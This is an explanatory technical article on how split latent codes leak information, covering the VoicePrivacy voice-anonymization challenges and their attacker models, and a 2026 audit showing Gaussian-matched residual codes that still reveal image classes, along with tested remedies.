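In split codes for speech, the class is usually the speaker, and the residual part should contain the words. Pitch and rhythm are often encoded separately. Voice anonymization can use such a code to replace the speaker's voice but keep the words.

Since 2020, a series of competitions called the VoicePrivacy Challenge has compared such systems. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, describe a baseline that works in three steps:

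1. Extract a vector of 512 numbers that describes the speaker, a series of vectors of 256 numbers that describe the speech sounds, and the pitch.
2. Replace the speaker vector with an average of 100 others, picked at random from the 200 that differ most from it in a large pool.
3. Synthesise speech from the new speaker vector and the original speech sounds and pitch.

The system discards the original class part. If an attacker can still identify the speaker by voice, the information must have come through the speech-sound vectors or the pitch. One team found that anonymization improved when they also adjusted the pitch statistics to match the new voice, with little effect on how accurately a speech recogniser transcribed the words. The original pitch had therefore carried some information about the speaker.

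An attacker has reference recordings of a known person and wants to know whether an anonymized recording comes from the same person. The 2020 evaluation defined three attackers, who differ in what they know and how they prepare.

| Attacker | Reference recordings | Speaker recogniser trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | original | original speech |
| Lazy-informed | anonymized by the same system | original speech |
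| Semi-informed | anonymized by the same system | anonymized speech |

The two informed attackers have the anonymization system but do not know which replacement voice it used for each recording. The semi-informed attacker corresponds to a fresh probe, because its recogniser learns from the same kind of speech it is tested on.

The evaluation reports the equal error rate, as Li and Mandt did. A higher rate means better privacy, up to 50%, which is the rate for blind guessing. One standard test set has 997 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,653 from different speakers. At an equal error rate of 30%, the recogniser would miss about 299 of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accept about 6,196 of the different-speaker pairs.

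### Why retraining makes the attacker stronger

Retraining the attacker's speaker recogniser on anonymized speech lowers the equal error rate, so the same recordings appear less private. According to *On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* (2021), speaker vectors from the retrained recogniser give the attacker better results than those from a recogniser trained on original speech. The official 2020 evaluation used only recognisers trained on original speech. The organisers afterwards added the semi-informed attacker, which uses a retrained recogniser, and it was the only attacker in the 2022 and 2024 evaluations.

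A recogniser trained on original speech can rely mostly on the sound of the voice, which anonymization replaces. It may not learn fainter cues, such as a habitual way of pronouncing certain sounds. Retraining on anonymized speech removes the easy cue, so the recogniser has to rely on whatever cues remain.

In *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023) showed a similar effect on a small scale. They generated artificial vowels from five known settings and trained an encoder that described each vowel with eight numbers. A predictor for one of the settings, the vowel's lowest resonance frequency, put 99% of its weight on a single number, so the encoder seemed to store the frequency almost entirely in that number.

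Zhang and colleagues then removed that number and retrained the predictor on the other seven. It could still estimate the frequency fairly well because, according to estimates of mutual information, two of the remaining numbers contained about 14% and 9% of the information needed to determine it. The original predictor had not needed this duplicate information, so its weights did not reveal it.

The way an attacker anonymizes the training speech can change the result. The system can give each speaker one replacement voice or choose a new one for every recording. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) reports that using a new voice for every training recording gives a lower equal error rate, and so a stronger attack. A likely reason is that a recogniser can learn to identify a speaker by a constant replacement voice, which doesn't help it recognise anyone else. If the voice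 keeps changing, the recogniser can only use traces of the original speaker.

### Stronger attackers in 2025 and 2026

Systems in the 2024 challenge had to preserve the speaker's emotion as well as the words, which is harder because the residual part has to keep more of how a person speaks. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes 36 systems from 13 teams. The organisers set minimum equal error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranked the systems within each category by how well other networks could recognise the words and emotions, so a system could not win by producing only silence.

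Several systems limit how much the residual part can hold. Two of the baselines use vector quantization, which replaces each speech-sound vector with an entry from a fixed list. This removes fine variation between speakers, but a series of entries can still identify the speaker. With a list of 256 entries, for example, each vector could carry up to 8 bits, and identifying one of 921 speakers takes less than 10 bits. Another baseline reduces the speech to a phonetic transcription and randomly alters the pitch and loudness of each sound, but keeps the original durations, so a speaker with an unusual rhythm might remain recognisable.

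The organisers then invited teams to attack some of the systems. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that the best attackers' equal error rates were 25% to 44% lower than the baseline attacker's.

If the baseline attacker had an equal error rate of 40%, for example, a relative reduction of 25% would lower it to 30%, and one of 44% would lower it to 22.4%. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the lower bound from Fano's inequality on the information about whether two recordings match would rise from 0.03 bits to 0.12 or 0.23 bits, even though the anonymized speech would be the same.

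An equal error rate near 50% therefore depends on the recogniser as well as the code, so a recogniser that generalises badly can make a system look private. This also applies to the 45.8% that Chazaridis and colleagues report for the residual part of their 2026 speech model.

### Fresh data and matching data

The experiments on text and speech show that a probe can overstate or understate a leak. Testing on fresh data guards against the first error, because the probe cannot succeed by recognising people or recordings from its training set. A probe may also miss information that takes an unfamiliar form in the code under test, and retraining on matching data lets it learn that form.

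Barrett and colleagues applied a probe trained on tweets to blogs, much as the ignorant attacker applies a recogniser trained on original speech to anonymized speech. Speech researchers no longer treat that attacker's failure as good evidence of privacy. By the same standard, a 50% score on blogs is weak evidence that the blogs' codes hide the author's gender.

The 2024 VoicePrivacy evaluation applies both safeguards. The attacker trains a speaker recogniser on anonymized recordings of 921 speakers and tests it on recordings of other speakers, anonymized by the same system. A low error rate therefore cannot come from memorising the test speakers. A high error rate can still mean that the recogniser is too weak, but not that it lacked training on anonymized speech.

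But both sets of recordings come from English audiobooks. Someone who wants to anonymize telephone calls would need to repeat the evaluation with calls and retrain the attacker on anonymized calls. Without retraining, a higher error rate might only mean that the attacker was not trained on telephone speech.

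## A 2026 audit: style codes that look random but reveal the class

In August 2026, Bach and colleagues showed that the residual part of a code can follow a standard Gaussian distribution exactly and still identify the class of every image. This invalidates the common practice of pushing the residual part towards that distribution and treating a close match as proof that it contains no class information. They also tested several models on handwritten digits. In their main model, a linear probe identified the digit from the residual part without error, and the decoder usually drew that digit even when the class part specified a different one.

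### What a Gaussian match measures

If the residual parts of all images together follow a standard Gaussian, a program can generate new images from random draws, as with a VAE. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) is an early example. Its network pushes a code of 15 numbers towards a Gaussian, and the decoder receives the digit's label separately. According to the paper, this "forces the network to retain all information independent of the label" in the code. The decoder does need the code for slant and stroke width, which the label doesn't supply, but the design doesn't prevent the code from containing the label as well.

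Averaged over all images, the KL term of a VAE is the sum of two quantities:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

q(z) is the distribution of codes across all images. The first quantity is the total information the code contains about the image, and the second is the mismatch between q(z) and the Gaussian. The model in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2017) penalizes only the mismatch. This lets the codes of different images "stay far away from each other", which improves the reconstructions, but it also lets the codes of different classes stay apart.

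A common measure of the mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares two sets of points, here the residual parts of real images and random draws from the Gaussian:

MMD² = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Two points have a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. If both sets come from the same distribution, the averages cancel and the result is close to zero. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so it cannot show whether the threes lie in one region and the sevens in another.

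### A perfect match that reveals the class

The counterexample of Bach and colleagues works in any number of dimensions, but one is enough to show it. Let z follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Cuts at −1.28, −0.84, −0.52, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.52, 0.84 and 1.28 divide the number line into ten intervals that z is equally likely to fall into. The intervals are numbered 0 to 9 from left to right, and the digit is the number of the interval that contains z. For example, if z is 0.6, the digit is 7.

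Labelling the intervals does not move the points, so z still follows the Gaussian exactly and every measure of mismatch is zero. But z determines the digit, so it contains all 3.32 bits of class information.

Bach and colleagues made this example deliberately extreme and do not suggest that trained encoders behave this way. The example proves only that no test of the overall distribution, however accurate, can rule out leakage.

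A different choice of intervals also defeats some tests that use the labels. Suppose z lies between −0.67 and 0.67 for class A and outside that range for class B. Each range holds half of the Gaussian's probability, and both classes have an average z of zero, so comparing class averages would not reveal the leak. A linear probe trained in the usual way would do no better than guessing, as with the parity code, but a small network could learn the rule.

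Some researchers even want a Gaussian code because it makes labels easier to predict. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduces a method for learning general-purpose image codes, proves that a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction is the best distribution for probes when the labels are not known in advance. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that the codes LeJEPA learns do not follow that distribution in practice. But the proof is another reason not to assume that a Gaussian code is uninformative.

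### Four sources of mismatch

To generate a digit k, a program draws a class part s from a distribution chosen for that digit, p(s|k), and independently draws a residual part z from the Gaussian, p(z). The decoder, however, learned from pairs that came from the same real image. These pairs have the distribution q(s,z|k). Bach and colleagues measure the difference by the KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over the classes:

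average KL(q(s,z|y) ‖ p(s|y) p(z))

For equally common classes, they prove that this mismatch is exactly the sum of four terms:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(z;y) + average KL(q(s|y) ‖ p(s|y)) + I(s;z|y)

The table lists the terms in the same order.

| Term | Example of the problem | How Bach and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch of the residual prior | real residual parts spread less widely than the Gaussian | MMD between all residual parts and the Gaussian |
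| Class leakage | the residual parts of threes and sevens lie in different regions | linear probe, and distance between the class averages |
| Mismatch of the class prior | the program draws class parts for a 3 from a region where the encoder places few threes | a loss already used in training |
| Dependence within a class | both parts of a 3 record how thick its strokes are | MMD between real pairs and pairs shuffled within a class |

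The measurements in the last column are only indirect indicators of the four terms. Bach and colleagues do not estimate the terms or their sum.

The proof starts by splitting the mismatch for a single class k:

log [q(s,z|k) / (p(s|k) p(z))] = log [q(s,z|k) / (q(s|k) q(z|k))] + log [q(s|k) / p(s|k)] + log [q(z|k) / p(z)]

Averaged over codes and classes, the first logarithm on the right gives the dependence within a class, the second gives the mismatch of the class prior, and the third gives the average divergence of each class's residual parts from the Gaussian. The third term splits into the average divergence of each class from the overall distribution, which is the leakage, and the divergence of the overall distribution from the Gaussian.

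In the example with ten intervals, each digit's codes occupy a tenth of the Gaussian, at ten times its density. The third logarithm is therefore log2 10, or 3.32 bits, for every digit. The codes for all digits together match the Gaussian perfectly, so all 3.32 bits are leakage. If the decoder took the digit from z, a random draw of z would land in the wrong interval 90% of the time, and the image would show the wrong digit.

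Dependence within a class can cause problems even if z reveals nothing about the digit. Suppose half of all threes have thick strokes and both parts of the code record the thickness, which makes the dependence 1 bit. In training, the decoder only receives pairs that agree. When the two parts are drawn independently, they disagree half the time, and the decoder was never trained on such pairs.

A class probe on the residual part tests only the leakage term. None of the four terms can be negative, so they cannot cancel, and the generated pairs match the real ones only if all four are zero. Zero leakage is therefore necessary for an exact match but not sufficient.

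The decomposition also misses some failures of separation. If the class part encodes the slant of a digit and the residual part does not, all four terms can be zero. Random generation would still work, but a swap would transfer the slant along with the digit. Detecting this requires probing the class part.

The mismatch between the codes also limits the mismatch between the decoded images, because decoding can't make two distributions less alike. But a large mismatch in the codes may have no visible effect, since the decoder may not use the leaked information.

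### The audit on handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues' main model, F-CS-WAE, splits its latent code into a class part of 64 numbers and a residual part of 128. Training uses the labels to group the class parts by digit, while an MMD penalty pushes the residual parts towards a Gaussian. For comparison, they trained four autoencoders without labels: an ordinary VAE, a Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE-MMD), and two VAEs that penalize dependence between the coordinates of the code (β-TCVAE and FactorVAE).

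Bach and colleagues encoded 2,048 MNIST test images, trained a single linear layer as the probe on 80% of the codes, and scored it on the remaining 20%. This is the new/new design, since the encoder had not been trained on any of these images. They gave the probe the mean of each residual part rather than a noisy sample.

| Model | MMD² from the Gaussian | Distance between class averages | Probe accuracy |
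|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.0002 | 2.86 | 87.4% |
| WAE-MMD | 0.0576 | 9.38 | 93.0% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.0002 | 2.30 | 73.9% |
| FactorVAE | 0.0009 | 2.27 | 75.9% |
| F-CS-WAE | 0.0013 | 6.27 | 100.0% |

Only the last row is evidence of a failed split. The other four models have no class part, so their single code has to describe the digit along with everything else, and a probe should detect it. Bach and colleagues call a plain VAE's code an inappropriate substitute for one meant to exclude the class. These four rows do support the narrower point that a code can be close to Gaussian and still contain class information. WAE-MMD is the weakest example, since its mismatch is many times larger than the others, perhaps because its training had not converged.

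The evidence is strong for F-CS-WAE. A further check could not reliably distinguish its residual parts from Gaussian draws (p ≈ 0.10), yet the probe identified the digit from them without a mistake. When each digit was compared with the Gaussian separately, the average MMD² was 21 times the figure for all digits together, and all ten digits were above that overall figure. The digits therefore occupy different regions that combine into something close to a Gaussian.

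Bach and colleagues also tested six methods designed to separate class information from the rest, including LORD and Ridgeway and Mozer's leakage filtering. They report one range of probe accuracy for each pair of methods, covering both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 15% to 40% for LORD and leakage filtering, 20% to 45% for two adversarial methods, and 25% to 50% for two methods that match the residual distribution of each class.

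These are fairer comparisons than the four models without a class part, and they suggest that explicit separation reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. They also suggest that LORD is less reliable than its chance-level scores on cars, toys and faces implied. But each method had only one training run per dataset, and the ranges don't show which method or dataset produced which score.

The usual quality measures did not reveal the leakage in F-CS-WAE. Its reconstructions scored 0.983 on a measure of image similarity that is 1 for identical images, and its clustering accuracy was 99.15%. Bach and colleagues calculated clustering accuracy by sorting the class parts into ten groups without using the labels, then matching each group to a digit to maximise agreement. The score is high because the class part identifies the digit almost perfectly, but the score doesn't depend on the residual part.

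Generation still failed. Bach and colleagues requested particular digits, drew the residual parts from the Gaussian, and had a separate classifier label the images. This classifier, trained only on real images, correctly labeled 99.4% of real test digits. Its label matched the requested digit in only 16% of the generated images. Most of the failures were clean, legible digits of the wrong class, and the model drew some digits, notably 8, far too often. Over five training runs, the average was again 16%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

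### Which part the decoder follows

The swap test shows why generation failed. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, Bach and colleagues took 100 pairs of images and combined the class part of one image with the residual part of the other. The separate classifier assigned 96.5% of the outputs to the digit that supplied the residual part. In a grid of examples with one class part per row and one residual part per column, the rows looked nearly the same.

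This is close to the degenerate solution, even though the class part contains an almost perfect description of the digit. Ridgeway and Mozer had similarly found that their model ignored the class part when they gave too much weight to reconstruction. F-CS-WAE trains on reconstruction alone for its first 50 rounds, but this does not seem to cause the leakage, because removing this phase left the probe accuracy at 100%.

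Swapped pairs may be unlike anything the decoder received in training, so its output might be weak evidence of how it normally works. Bach and colleagues made two checks to address this concern. In the first, they measured how far different pairs lie from the pairs seen in training, using pairs whose two parts came from the same image as the baseline. Pairs from different images of the same digit were 1.2 times as far away, and the decoder still drew the right digit. Pairs from different digits were 2.1 times as far away, and the output mostly lost the digit of the class part.

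The first check shows that recombining the parts does not by itself disrupt decoding. It cannot show which part determines the digit, because both parts come from threes.

The second check is more informative. Bach and colleagues kept the class part fixed and gradually changed the residual part from that of another image of the same digit to that of an image of a different digit. The output changed to the new digit about 38% of the way along, well before the pair was as far from the training pairs as a fully swapped pair is. They conclude that unfamiliar pairs cannot fully explain the result, but acknowledge that the objection still has some force.

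The objection would matter more if the aim were to describe how the decoder behaves on real images. In training, both parts always specify the same digit, so the decoder never receives conflicting parts. Mismatched pairs are also unfamiliar largely because of the leak. If the residual parts had the same distribution for every digit, and did not depend on the class part within a digit, the class part of a 3 combined with the residual part of a 7 would look like any other pair. A decoder that fails on such pairs is also unsuitable for recombining images, whatever the cause.

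### Remedies and what they leave behind

Bach and colleagues tried four ways to remove the leak:

- Per-class matching compares the residual parts of each digit separately with the Gaussian. In the example with ten intervals, it would penalize every interval.
- A second form of conditional matching follows the fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues.
- The HSIC penalty reduces a general measure of statistical dependence between the residual part and the label.
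- Gradient reversal is a form of adversarial training in which the encoder receives the classifier's training signal with the sign reversed.

A fifth version, the joint penalty, also targets the dependence between the two parts within a class. Bach and colleagues measured this dependence by comparing real pairs with pairs whose residual parts they had shuffled among images of the same digit. Shuffling breaks any link between the parts but doesn't change either part's distribution within the class.

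| Remedy | Probe accuracy | Distance between class averages | Dependence within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.27 | 0.0037 |
| Per-class matching | 42.6% | 1.22 | 0.0043 |
| Conditional matching | 46% | 1.25 | 0.0042 |
| HSIC penalty | 37% | 1.08 | 0.0041 |
| Gradient reversal | 21% | 0.82 | 0.0044 |
| Joint penalty | 40% | 1.15 | 0.0016 |

All the remedies reduced the leak without removing it. By Fano's inequality, a probe accuracy of 42.6% implies at least 0.52 bits of class information, and 21% implies at least 0.08 bits. According to the paper's text, 42.6% is higher than the accuracy for three of the four models without a class part, but the paper's table shows that it is lower than all four.

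The four remedies aimed only at leakage did not reduce the dependence within a class. It remained four to five times the level expected from independent parts, and the small change from per-class matching was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The joint penalty cut the dependence by more than half. Five training runs on each dataset gave the same pattern, so this result is among the most secure in the study. It confirms that the leakage and dependence terms can vary separately.

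The ranking by probe accuracy is less secure. Each accuracy in the table comes from one training run and about 410 test codes, so sampling alone gives it a 95% margin of error of roughly four or five points. Gradient reversal is clearly ahead of the others, but conditional matching and per-class matching are too close to rank. Accuracy also varies between training runs. On CIFAR-10, two versions of the main model trained separately with the same settings gave probe accuracies of 86.9% and 81.7%.

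Increasing the weight of per-class matching shows that the distance between class averages is a poor substitute for a probe.

| Weight | Distance, MNIST | Probe accuracy, MNIST | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.21 | 99.9% | 3.74 | 81.7% |
| 0.03 | 3.27 | 99.8% | 2.48 | 69.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.12 | 99.3% | 2.03 | 58.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.55 | 84.5% | 1.59 | 51.3% |
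| 1 | 1.22 | 42.6% | 1.05 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 43.0% | 0.95 | 28.5% |

On MNIST, a weight of 0.1 reduced the distance between the averages by two thirds, but the probe still identified the digit 99.3% of the time, so the digits evidently still occupied separate regions. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. Reconstruction quality hardly changed at any weight, even when much of the leak was removed.

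A linear probe may understate how much class information remains, especially after gradient reversal, which trains the encoder to defeat a classifier. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover attributes that earlier methods, including adversarial ones, were meant to remove. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), linear probes scored near chance on a feature that a network had suppressed, but a probe built from decision trees detected it with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.72. The 21% for gradient reversal is therefore best treated as a minimum.

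Gradient reversal can also make leakage worse. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) examined networks that classify images of cervical cells and tried to remove information about which larger image each cell came from. In one network, gradient reversal made the source easier to identify, raising accuracy from 29.5% to 55.1%. A method that works on MNIST may therefore not work on another network or dataset.

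### Changes to the design

Bach and colleagues also tested whether one feature of F-CS-WAE caused the leak. They made six separate changes, such as shrinking the residual part, using a different distribution for the class part, and removing a classifier that helps train the class part. Probe accuracy never fell below 92.6% on MNIST or 44.0% on CIFAR-10.

Shrinking the residual part had the largest effect on both datasets, lowering probe accuracy from 100% to 92.6% on MNIST and from 86.9% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would therefore have badly underestimated the importance of size. Some of the drop may occur only because a smaller code describes the image less well. The effect of removing the classifier is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Removing it reduced clustering accuracy on MNIST from 99% to 55.4%, and an encoder that no longer represents digits well has less class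 information to leak.

Without any remedy, the probe was less accurate on datasets with more varied images. It scored 100% on MNIST, 97.7% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 86.9% on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Bach and colleagues suggest that variety within a class weakens the link between the residual part and the class. Another possible explanation is that classes of varied photographs are harder to separate with a linear probe, even if the code contains just as much information about them.

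### Generating images without removing the leak

Bach and colleagues also found a way to generate the right digit without retraining the model. They drew z from a narrower Gaussian fitted to the residual parts of the requested digit, instead of from the overall Gaussian. In a second version, they used a collection of residual parts taken from real images. The table gives the share of images in which a separate classifier found the requested class, averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations.

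| Source of the residual part | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Gaussian | 16% ± 3 | 10% ± 3 |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 96% ± 2 | 43% ± 7 |
| Collection of real residual parts | 95% ± 2 | 86% ± 5 |

The fitted Gaussian almost solved the problem on MNIST but failed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. The collection did much better on CIFAR-10, probably because the residual parts of a class such as "truck" do not form a single Gaussian cloud. It also produced more varied images. Bach and colleagues had reduced the fitted Gaussian's spread to a quarter of its measured value, which did little harm to digits but made photographs of the same class look too much alike.

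The results also help to separate the four terms. Both alternatives still draw the class part and the residual part independently, so they don't remove the dependence within a class. Yet on MNIST they raised the share of correct digits from 16% to about 95%. The leak therefore accounts for nearly all of the wrong digits, and the dependence within a class, although real, seems to have little effect on which digit appears. It may still affect how natural the images look.

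This method is useful only for generating images of a chosen class. The residual part still identifies the digit, so an attacker who sees the code learns as much as before. The method also doesn't help to draw a 3 in the handwriting of a particular 7, because the residual part of that 7 would still make the decoder draw a 7.
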